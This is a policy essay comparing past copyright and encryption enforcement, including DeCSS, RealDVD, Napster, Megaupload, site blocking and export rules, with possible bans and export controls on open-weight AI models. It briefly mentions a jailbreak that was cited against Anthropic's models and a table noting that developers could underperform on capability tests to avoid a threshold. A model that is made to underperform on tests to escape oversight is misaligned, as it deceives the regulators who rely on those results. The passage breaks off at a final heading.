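RealNetworks, a larger company known for its media player, launched a copying program called RealDVD in September 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *RealDVD copying software dies in $4.5-million settlement* (2010) reports that a court halted sales after four days, by which time about 2,700 people had bought it. Judge Marilyn Patel, who had ruled for Daniel Bernstein in the encryption cases a decade earlier, ruled against RealNetworks in August 2009. JURIST's *Federal judge enjoins RealNetworks from selling DVD copying software* (2009) reports that she thought it might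 well be fair for someone to keep a backup of a disc they own, but that this did not entitle a company to sell the tool for making one.

The company settled the following March. According to RealNetworks (2010), it paid the studios $4.5 million for their legal costs, accepted a permanent ban, and began refunding its customers. It also agreed to switch off the online service that supplied RealDVD with cover art and film details.

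These suits succeeded where the campaign against DeCSS had failed because the targets had addresses, bank accounts and shareholders. A determined person could still find free software to copy a DVD, but a shopper could no longer buy a supported product from a well-known company. It is unclear how much copying this prevented. Nobody seems to have counted the people who would have bought RealDVD but did not look for a free alternative, and four days of sales are too few to estimate their number.

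### Withdrawing a model

If a platform such as Hugging Face deletes a model, nobody can download it from that page anymore. Whether copies survive elsewhere probably depends on who wanted the model and how long it was up. Johansen withdrew his source code within a day, but one capable stranger already had it. Far more people would download a leading developer's weights in the first hours, while a little-known model might have no other copies when its author deleted it.

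The platform would also have to find copies uploaded under other names. It can detect exact copies by comparing checksums, short codes like those the PGP volunteers used to catch scanning errors. But fine-tuning a model changes its weights and therefore its checksum, and compressing the file changes the checksum too. A determined uploader could therefore get past an automatic check, and the platform would then need people to examine suspicious models one by one.

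Protesters sang DeCSS and printed it on T-shirts, but they could not do the same with 94 gigabytes of weights. They could instead share the code that identifies a BitTorrent download. That code can be as short as 20 bytes, hardly longer than the AACS key, and it works for as long as someone is still sharing the file. If Congress passed a distribution ban modelled on the DMCA and courts applied Kaplan's test for links, the ban would cover someone who posted the code to spread a banned model, but probably not a journalist who mentioned that copies existed.

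Companies that sell access to open models would be in a similar position to 321 Studios and RealNetworks. A court could order them to stop offering a banned model, and most would obey within days. Most of their customers would switch to something else, which could greatly reduce ordinary use of the model even with the weights still in circulation. People running the model on their own machines would notice no difference, whereas the RealNetworks settlement turned off some online features of copies already sold.

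Any estimate of how often removal works has to account for failures being easier to notice than successes. Corley, Touretzky and Digg are famous because they resisted or because the file kept coming back. The roughly 25 websites that took DeCSS down in November 1999 appear in the record only as a number. Johansen's withdrawal of the source code is known because Demsky kept a copy and a court later read the chat logs. If nobody had downloaded the code that day, the withdrawal would have succeeded completely and there would have been nothing to report.

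A fair count for AI models would cover every model that developers and platforms had withdrawn, including the obscure ones, and check which were still available some months later, though it would miss private copies. It would probably show that removal works more often than the well-known cases suggest, but mainly for models that few people wanted. A model dangerous enough for a government to ban would probably attract as much interest as DeCSS did, so an attempt to remove it would be more likely to fail, as the well-known attempts did.

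## Enforcement against file-sharing services and users

The record companies could not remove every copied song, so they tried to make copying harder or riskier and to draw people back to buying music. They sued services and individual users, and later governments seized servers and courts ordered internet providers to block websites. Economists have compared sales and web traffic before and after several of these actions, so there is much better evidence of their effects than there is for the encryption controls or DeCSS.

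### Napster, Grokster and LimeWire

American copyright law had two established kinds of secondary liability. A company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew about its users' infringement and materially helped them, and for vicarious infringement if it made money from infringement that it had the right and ability to stop. Napster fitted both descriptions because it ran the central index and could delete songs from it. It lost in the Ninth Circuit in February 2001 and went offline that July.

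Many similar services followed, including Gnutella, Kazaa and Grokster (Adermon and Liang, *Piracy, Music and Movies*, 2010). These had no central index that the company supplying the software could edit. Users' computers passed search requests to one another, so the company could not see what people were sharing. Two courts ruled for Grokster for that reason. They relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Sony could sell video recorders because the machines had substantial lawful uses, even though some buyers would infringe copyright.

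In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's decision. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", regardless of how the product works. Grokster had courted former Napster users, had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted songs, and earned more from advertising as more people used its software. Grokster shut down that November.

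The company behind LimeWire, a popular program for the Gnutella network, lost in court on the same ground in 2010. A judge ordered it to disable the program, and it later paid the record labels $105 million. But the network could run without the company, and within weeks someone had released an unofficial version of the program.

BitTorrent gave copyright owners even less to sue, because it is a protocol that anyone can build into a program. Its users still have to find the files, so websites that list downloads became the next targets. In 2006, Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, which later became the largest of these sites. A court convicted four of its operators in April 2009, but the site kept running.

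It is hard to tell how much copying these suits prevented, because fast internet connections were spreading at the same time. The companies that lost closed or paid, but each new file-sharing design depended less on any company, and record sales kept falling throughout the decade.

### Notice and takedown

Most online companies do not set out to help pirates, but some of their users upload infringing files. The DMCA, the 1998 law that the studios used against DeCSS, gives these companies a safe harbour, which protects them from damages if they follow certain rules. A website that stores users' files must register an agent to receive complaints, remove a file promptly when the copyright owner sends a valid notice, and cut off repeat infringers. It loses the protection if it ignores infringement it knows about or profits directly from infringement it could control. If the uploader objects to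 a removal, the website restores the file within 14 business days unless the copyright owner has sued.

Under these rules a host has little reason to check whether a complaint is right, because removing the file is safe and keeping it risks a lawsuit.

Takedowns can raise sales. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study by Reimers of a private company that searched for pirated e-books, made websites remove them and had search engines delist them. Sales of the affected titles rose 15 per cent.

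An internet provider that only carries traffic has no file to remove, so its main duty under the safe harbour is to disconnect subscribers who repeatedly infringe. In 2018 record companies sued the American provider Cox Communications for ignoring more than 163,000 notices about its subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages, but upheld the finding of contributory liability.

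On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding as well. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the new rule, that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough, as Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. But Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, argued for keeping other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

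The ruling removes most of the legal pressure on network operators to disconnect customers. Its effect on hosts is less certain. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible implications for social media platforms and generative AI services. If knowing about infringement no longer makes a host liable for contributory infringement, the host has less need for the safe harbour and less reason to act on notices. But hosts can still be vicariously liable, and because they store and deliver files, a copyright owner might accuse them of direct infringement. Most large hosts will probably keep removing files, because they have already built the systems to do it and losing a case could still be very expensive.

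### Suing and warning users

In 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, began suing people who shared songs. According to *Lesson Spurned*, its main aim was to educate the public and deter users in general, rather than to stop the people it sued. InternetNews' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that soon after the RIAA announced its plan to sue, weekly visitors to the file-sharing services Morpheus and iMesh fell by 15 and 16 per cent. That week included the Fourth of July holiday, which may explain some of the drop.

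Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, tracked more than 2,000 file sharers during the campaign. Most heavy sharers offered fewer songs after the threats, usually far fewer, but plenty of music remained available. One person can supply a song to many others, so a song can remain easy to find even after a large fall in the number of people offering it.

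The RIAA had pursued about 35,000 people by the time it gave up mass lawsuits in 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset went to trial and ended up owing $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. But tens of millions of Americans were sharing files, so each had only a tiny chance of being sued. Adermon and Liang note that file sharing rose again after an announcement that only major offenders were in danger.

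Sweden provides a cleaner test. On 1 April 2009 it introduced a law known as IPRED, after the European directive behind it. The law let copyright owners ask a court to make an internet provider identify the customer behind an IP address. Courts would do this only if the customer had uploaded copyrighted material or downloaded a great deal of it. But BitTorrent users upload pieces of a file while they download it, so most of them could be identified under the law. Swedish internet traffic fell 40 per cent overnight when the law took effect.

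*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 per cent and increased music sales by 36 per cent in its first six months. After that the effects almost disappeared. The paper's 2010 draft suggests that people may have decided they had overestimated the risk, because copyright owners had brought only a few cases and had not yet obtained any customer's name. Several internet providers had also announced that they would destroy the records needed to identify customers.

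In the draft, only digital music sales were still higher after six months. Some people whom the law deterred from piracy may have found a legal service they liked. But the market was also changing in other ways. Music Business Journal's *National Power and Music Sellers* reports that Sweden's legal digital sales rose 99 per cent in 2009, when the Swedish streaming service Spotify was growing. Spotify had also opened in Norway and Finland, so the comparison with those countries removes some of its influence, but not all of it if Swedes adopted the service faster. A court also convicted The Pirate Bay's operators in the law's first month.

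France's HADOPI law, also from 2009, relied on warnings, which a new agency sent first by email and then by registered post. After a third offence within a year, the agency could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the customer's internet account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared French sales on iTunes, Apple's online music shop, with sales in five other European countries. It concluded that the law had raised French iTunes sales by 22 to 25 per cent, though digital sales were only about a fifth of the French music market.

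The increase began in spring 2009, while parliament was still debating the law. The agency did not send its first notice until September 2010, and it had punished nobody by May 2011, when the data end. So if the law caused the increase, people were responding mostly to the publicity. The researchers could not tell whether the effect was fading by the end of the period they studied.

The news site TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French iTunes sales had grown faster before the law than after it. This does not refute the study, which compared French sales with sales elsewhere, because French sales had not pulled ahead before March 2009. A more serious concern is that something other than the law may have raised French sales that spring. To test for this, the study compared genres. It estimated a 30 per cent increase for rap and hip-hop, which people pirated heavily, and a 7 per cent increase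 for genres such as classical and jazz. The law would be expected to raise sales of heavily pirated music more, but neither estimate was statistically significant. The IFPI, the record industry's international body, also paid one of the researchers to present the results.

### Megaupload and kino.to

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where people store files and share links to them. It held 25 petabytes of data and reportedly accounted for 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice closed it and seized the servers, which made all its files unavailable.

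Danaher and Smith (2014) measured the effect of Megaupload's closure on legal sales in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, using three film studios' figures for online purchases and rentals in 12 countries. They reasoned that the closure should matter most where Megaupload had been popular. Nearly 17 per cent of Spanish internet users had visited it or its sister site in the month before the closure, compared with less than 2 per cent of Americans. Sales rose more in the countries where it had been more popular. Danaher and Smith estimated that the closure increased the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. They saw no clear sign of the effect fading by the end of that period, when their data stopped. The increase came to roughly 15,000 to 19,000 extra purchases and 39,000 to 47,000 extra rentals a week, so only a small fraction of Megaupload's users had switched to paying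 for these studios' films.

German police had less success with kino.to, which they raided in June 2011. The site had 79 per cent of the German market for unlicensed film and television streaming, but it was a directory of about 1.3 million links to files stored almost entirely on other companies' servers. Most of those files stayed online after the raid.

Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, examined the browsing records of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. After the raid on kino.to, people who had used it visited piracy sites 27 per cent less than they otherwise would have. The fall was steepest in the first five weeks, after which many of these users found other sites. Across all the Germans in the sample, visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5 per cent, and visits to legal sources of films did not measurably increase. In the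 following six months, two sites took about a third of the market each and 17 smaller ones shared the rest, so police would have had to raid several sites to repeat even this modest result.

Press coverage of the raid may have attracted new users to piracy. A hundred people in the German sample had never used kino.to but read a news story about its closure, and their visits to piracy sites rose by about 35 per cent. The increase came mainly from people who read articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. The group is small, but the pattern resembles the response to the letters about the AACS key.

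Closing Megaupload did more for legal sales, probably because the seizure removed the films themselves and frightened other sites. Within days, two competing cyberlockers, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded. The difference probably also reflects German viewers' poor legal options in 2011, when Netflix had not yet reached Europe and few services rented films online.

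### Blocking websites in the United Kingdom

A government often cannot seize a server in another country, so courts in many countries have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. The provider stops translating the site's name into the numerical address a browser needs, so the page does not load. The site and its files remain online, and users can still reach them through a copy of the site under a new name or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

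Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of website blocking that the High Court imposed on six internet providers, which together held 98 per cent of the British market. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | The Pirate Bay | 19 video sites | 53 video sites |
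| Visits to other piracy sites | Rose at torrent sites | Fell at cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming services by affected users | No lasting change | Up 8 per cent | Up 7 to 12 per cent |

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone sent its users to other sites. When the court blocked many sites together, some users gave up and turned to paid services. The researchers think this is because most people who lose one site already know another. If they lose all the sites they know, they have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how to use it and risk downloading a virus, so a subscription may seem less trouble. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, because it should also have reduced visits to torrent sites, and those visits did not fall in 2013.

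The gains were modest. The 2014 blocks led affected users to visit a paid service roughly one extra time every four to six months. The researchers estimated that 44,000 to 60,000 people took out new subscriptions, equal to 2 or 3 per cent of Netflix's British growth that year. They followed users for only three months after each round of blocks and accept that the effect may have faded as people learned to trust new pirate sites.

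The film industry's trade association helps fund the Carnegie Mellon research centre behind the Megaupload and British studies. Danaher told TorrentFreak, for its article *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the centre's agreements guarantee his right to publish regardless of what the studios think of the results. A separate study by Claussen and Peukert, two of the researchers who found so little effect from the kino.to raid, supports the main finding about Megaupload. It concluded that closing the site increased cinema revenue for big films but reduced it for small ones.

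Congress has been wary of site blocking since January 2012, when it shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act after Wikipedia and other websites went dark in protest. Two bills revived the idea in 2025. Representative Zoe Lofgren's Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act would let copyright owners ask a federal court to make large internet providers block foreign piracy sites, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a similar bill, the Block BEARD Act. After *Cox*, copyright owners have more reason to want such a law, because they can no longer use the threat of damages to get internet providers to help.

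### Enforcement or cheap streaming

Piracy as a whole is still common. MUSO, a company that tracks it, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy sites worldwide in 2024, down from about 229 billion the year before. Television accounted for the largest share, while music, where the fight over file-sharing began, accounted for only about 14 billion.

Recorded-music revenue fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to IFPI figures. By 2024 it had risen to $29.6 billion, not adjusted for inflation, and most of it came from streaming. The American lawsuits against users ended years before the recovery began, which suggests that streaming contributed more to it than the lawsuits did.

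The best evidence that legal supply matters comes from the American television network NBC's withdrawal of its programmes from iTunes in December 2007. Danaher and three colleagues found in 2010 that piracy of those programmes then rose by about 11 per cent, although the law and its enforcement had not changed. The increase in pirated downloads was about twice the number of iTunes sales before the withdrawal, so some customers, once they started pirating, apparently downloaded more than they had bought.

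Piracy is now far more common for television than for music, even though copyright owners can use the same laws for both. One music subscription covers nearly every well-known song, while a viewer may need several subscriptions to watch the popular programmes. This fits the view that convenient legal supply caused most of the lasting decline in music piracy, although free music on advertising-funded services probably helped too.

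Enforcement may still have helped legal services find customers. The British blocks pushed some people towards subscriptions, and Swedish digital sales stayed up after the fear of prosecution faded. Hughes and Smith (2024), in *Copyright Professors and Economists*, count 35 peer-reviewed studies of how copyright infringement affects legal sales, but far less research compares the effects of enforcement with those of better legal supply.

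### What would replace an open-weight model

These results suggest that a ban on a model could reduce casual use if it closed several sources at once and people had a lawful alternative. That alternative would depend on the rule and on why someone wanted the model.

If a rule bans only models that fail a safety test, the obvious substitute for a banned model is an open-weight model that passed. A hospital could still run it on its own machines, and a business could still fine-tune it. It would also be free, whereas Netflix had to persuade people to pay for what they had been getting for free. If the approved model were nearly as good, most users would have little reason to look for the banned one.

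A ban on all powerful open-weight models would leave only closed ones. These would suit many people who want help with writing or programming, but not a hospital that cannot send patient records to another company. They would also be a poor substitute for a business that worries about losing access the way Anthropic's customers lost it in June 2026. Such users would have a reason to keep old weights or look for foreign ones. No lawful substitute would satisfy someone who wanted the banned model for the ability that made it fail the test.

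Closing the sources of a banned model would need more care than it did for films. The British method blocks a whole website, so using it against Hugging Face would also cut people off from the approved models. The government would do better to have Hugging Face remove the banned model and to block only sites that refused. Record companies search for pirated songs because they lose money from them, but nobody loses sales when a banned model circulates, so a government agency would have to pay to find the copies. If the agency published a list of banned models and the sites offering them, the list might attract users to those sites, as press coverage apparently did for kino.to.

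*Cox* is a ruling on copyright law, so it would not stop Congress from making a host liable for keeping a banned model online after a notice. If Congress instead copied the *Cox* rule, a general-purpose host that only knew it was hosting a banned model would not be secondarily liable, but a site set up to distribute banned models would be.

Site blocking would also affect model users less often than film viewers. Someone who pirates films has to find a new file for each film and may give up during any search, while someone who wants a model has to download it only once. Blocks would therefore mainly hinder people who have not yet downloaded a model.

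Threatening individual users looks even less promising. Copyright owners found BitTorrent users because they reveal their internet addresses to the people they exchange files with. Running a downloaded model at home does not expose an address in this way. Swedish file sharers seem to have lost their fear within six months because copyright owners identified so few of them, and people running a model privately would be even harder to identify. Companies would take the threat more seriously, since an employee could report them and a customer might ask which model they were using.

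## Foreign supply and today's export rules for model weights

A government can punish its own developers, hosts and users, but it has little power over someone who publishes a file abroad. Export officials call part of this problem foreign availability, meaning that countries not covered by the control can supply an equivalent product. Foreign availability was the software industry's main argument against the encryption rules in the 1990s. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, and both the American and Chinese governments tried out new export rules for AI models.

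### Foreign encryption in 1999

The best count of foreign encryption products appeared in June 1999, about six months before the US government dropped most of its export controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used strong ciphers such as Triple DES. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. Hoffman and colleagues thought foreign products were on average as good as American ones, a more favorable assessment than the National Research Council's three years earlier. They also collected advertisements in which foreign companies suggested that American encryption involved red tape and might be weak.

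Like the 1996 survey, this one counted products, not their users. But foreign skill in cryptography was no longer in doubt. In October 2000 the US government chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers, as its new encryption standard.

The United States tried to get other governments to adopt its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was a weak means of doing so. Under CoCom, its Cold War predecessor, any member could veto another member's sale to the Soviet bloc, but Wassenaar has no veto. Its 64-bit limit on key length, adopted in December 1998, exempted public-domain software, so free programs could use keys of any length. Neither China nor Israel, one of the larger foreign suppliers, belonged to the group. Within a year of the limit's adoption, Germany, a member, was paying programmers to develop GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP. The members dropped the limit in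 December 2000.

CoCom had a better record, but its members shared an enemy and it mostly controlled physical goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from CoCom for controls on China, questions whether American export controls, even those on semiconductors, are as effective as their advocates claim.

### The 2025 rule and the exclusion for published weights

The Biden administration wrote the first US export rule for model weights in January 2025, during its last days in office. The rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual multiplications and additions). Developers would have needed a licence to send those weights to most countries. The rule excluded any model whose weights were public, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats as the rule's central flaw.

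The rule also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. A foreign buyer denied such a model could download a better one, so requiring a licence would have achieved nothing. This exclusion built foreign availability into the rule, because each release of a stronger open model, from any country, would have freed more closed models from control.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Weights then fell under the general export rules, including the published-information exclusion, so a developer does not need permission to publish them.

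The Commerce Department can narrow this exclusion, as it did for encryption. A 2020 rule kept controls on files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even after someone posts them online. Officials could write a similar exception for model weights, though developers would challenge it on constitutional grounds, and it would bind only developers within reach of American law.

### The June 2026 directive

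The first American export control on an AI model applied to two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to the two models, which were its most capable. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department cited a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in this case those against cyberattacks. Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everybody, including Americans.

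The State Department's 1994 advice on encryption websites depended on a visitor's location, which a website can estimate. Nationality is much harder to establish, and a rule based on it also affects a company's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and that the ban locked most of their engineers out of their own models. The second claim is overstated, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign. Even so, a company that obeyed such a rule for long would have had to reorganise its research.

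Commerce reversed the decision, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. By then competitors had made use of the episode. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls", much as foreign encryption companies had promoted their products in 1999.

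Graylin and Rosenwasser consider all three announcements responses to the directive. Nobody can train a competitive model overnight, so the directive can have affected only the announcements' timing and marketing. The longer-term damage they describe is more plausible, because a foreign business that lost access in one evening has a reason to keep a model it can run itself.

### Is hosted access an export?

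Lawyers disagreed about whether the directive had controlled an export, since the weights never left Anthropic's control. Under Commerce Department regulations, an export is normally a shipment or transmission out of the country, but releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts. A foreign customer of a hosted model sends in a question and gets an answer but learns nothing about the weights.

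Commerce's own earlier guidance supports the critics. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the department said that renting computing power to foreign customers was not itself an export, though software or technology the provider sent them could still need a licence. By that reasoning, the government could control a particular answer, such as one containing restricted technical instructions, but not access to the model.

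The argument for the government is that a capable model, like an engineer, can produce restricted know-how on request, and that nobody can review every answer before it goes out. If the safeguards have failed, blocking access may be the only way to stop the know-how from getting out. This is a serious practical argument, but it would also justify controlling many other online services, and Congress has a better claim than an agency to decide whether export law should go that far. The department's reversal left that question open.

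The directive worked in the narrow sense that Anthropic obeyed it at once. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could not have cut off access to the model, and it would have had a strong defence under the published-information exclusion. Current American export law is therefore toughest on developers who have kept control of their models.

### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026, and within a day it overtook Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for coding web interfaces. No Chinese model had done this before, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. K3 ranked third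 overall in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

For eleven days, then, people could use K3 while only Moonshot had the weights. During that time, only the Chinese government was in a position to prevent their publication.

American export controls were of little use against K3 because they govern what leaves the country. For example, in January 2025 Commerce put Z.ai on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The listing made it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology but did not stop Americans from downloading its models.

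Commerce has a separate power over foreign communications technology, which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky depended on subscriptions and regular updates, so the ban could cut its customers off. A similar ban on Moonshot would not cut off people who have already downloaded K3, because they need nothing more from the company.

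The wider restrictions under discussion that summer included a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, which Amodei opposed, and mandatory testing, which he preferred. Signatories of Microsoft's open letter argued that building an open ecosystem that reached every part of the economy would matter more to American leadership in AI than a single frontier model. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

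Governments found it easier to restrict their own use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to keep the company's models off its systems. These bans protect official data and deny the developer some customers, but they do not stop private companies or criminals from using the same weights.

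In the autumn, federal policy on new models still rested on a voluntary review. The executive order of 2 June that set up the review states that it does not require licensing. If MacCarthy is right that the review leaves out open models, the federal government had no regular procedure for dealing with another model like K3.

### Where a control can still work

If Khawam is right that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, the strongest chokepoint for an American model is its developer, before release. A control there could be effective, but an article in Just Security warns against applying ordinary export licensing to open models. Developers would have to check who their customers were, which would end open access, and the rule would do little about misuse inside the United States.

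The only way Washington can constrain a Chinese model before its release is to limit the supply of chips used to train it. Another Just Security article argues that export controls still impose costs and delays on semiconductor manufacturing, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Moonshot says it made its computing 250 per cent more efficient despite limited hardware. If so, it got about three and a half times as much work out of each chip, which would offset a large part of a shortage.

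Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. The controls could therefore slow the development of Chinese models while increasing the share that anyone can download.

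Once a model's weights are released, the remaining point of control is the hardware needed to run a large model at full capacity, which Webster says can cost millions of dollars.

### China's draft rules

In early July 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report that CNAS describes. The options included banning public release. Moonshot still published K3 later that month. Webster argues that officials could have stopped the release, and concludes that they did not consider it an unacceptable risk.

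He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change their minds, since the authorities already watch China's internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests would be more likely to do so. In July, a joint American and British government assessment had found recent Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive cyber abilities, which may help explain why Beijing had not acted.

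On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, with public comment open until 15 November. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion weights, which means exporters would need a licence. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies at all.

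Whether a company would need a licence depends on how it supplies the model. In answers to reporters (2026), the ministry set out how the rules would apply once final:

- Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, falls outside the control.
- Publishing the weights of a restricted model counts as an export, but qualifies for an automatic licence that the ministry says will be nearly immediate.
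- Installing a restricted model on machines abroad needs a licence, which can be automatic if the developer uses its own cloud there.
- Letting foreigners use the model through an API (a connection that lets another company's software send it requests), an app or a website is not a technology export. Neither is putting a small version on a user's device.

China therefore proposed to leave unrestricted the kind of access that the American directive had cut off. It also proposed stricter rules for installing a model privately abroad than for publishing it to the whole world. That difference makes little sense as a way to keep models from foreigners, but more sense if Beijing wants its open models to spread while it monitors commercial deals. The closest American precedent is the January 2000 rule on open-source encryption, under which a programmer who posted code online only had to notify the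 government.

Officials could stop granting the licence automatically, though. A later CNAS commentary described the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, and the draft's licensing procedure would let Beijing make that shift without writing a new law.

### The registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax

The ministry began requiring information from companies before the list was final. From 16 October, anyone planning to export a listed technology had to register first, and companies with an export already under way had to register too. They had to identify themselves and the recipient, and give the destination, purpose and expected value of the deal.

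Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. However, the announcement required only registration and mentioned no test that a model had to pass. The procedure was quick for these two companies, but that is not evidence that anyone had examined their models for dangerous abilities.

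Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete AI Model Export Registration* (2026) reports that MiniMax had registered some recent models and some unreleased ones. A start-up founder told the news service that smaller companies previously had to guess what was allowed and often avoided foreign business to be safe. American encryption companies had made much the same complaint. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

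Yuyuan Tantian's *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About* says the purpose of registration is to learn in advance what companies want to export. The Chinese system could achieve that without blocking any releases. American encryption licensing had a similar purpose.

### Two trillion weights and 40 bits

Yuyuan Tantian lists three numerical standards in the draft: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, and performance among the world's top ten. The United States chose the same operations threshold in January 2025 and abandoned it that May. The table compares the three standards with the 40-bit limit on encryption keys.

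| Threshold | How officials could check it | How a developer could stay below it | What would make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit key | Test the product | Shorten the key, which weakens the product | Cheaper computing |
| Two trillion weights | Count them in the file | Build a smaller model | Small models that match older large ones |
| 10²⁶ training operations | Inspect the developer's records | Train more efficiently | Better training methods |
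| World's top ten | Compare test results | Avoid or underperform on the tests | Little, since the ranking moves with the field |

The number of weights in a model is only loosely related to what it can do, whereas key length was a fairly direct measure of the work needed to read a message, which was what the intelligence agencies cared about. By Xinhua's figures, K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, are both over the two-trillion line. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is under it with 1.6 trillion, according to the investor blog post *From 1.6 Trillion to 5 Trillion* (2026). These numbers alone are not grounds for concluding that Qwen3.8 is dangerous and V4 Pro is safe.

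The two size standards can also disagree. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each weight in use and each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at a time. Large models such as K3 use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights are active for any token. Suppose a model has three trillion weights but uses 50 billion at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

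6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the training limit, although the model is well over the size limit. A model with 400 billion weights that used all of them for each of 45 trillion training tokens would need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put it over the training limit but far below the size limit. The number of models the draft covers depends heavily on whether a model must exceed one limit or all of them.

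American companies had to sell weaker encryption to meet the 40-bit limit, but a Chinese company might get under the limit of two trillion weights with little loss of ability by training a smaller model for longer. However, exceeding the limit would harm the Chinese company less than exceeding the 40-bit limit harmed an American one, because it could still offer the larger model through an API or publish it under the automatic licence.

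The Chinese ministry promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had updated the AI entries over several months as the industry changed. The top-ten standard should need the least updating, but it would stop covering a dangerous model once ten others had overtaken it, even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

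### Does foreign supply defeat a national control?

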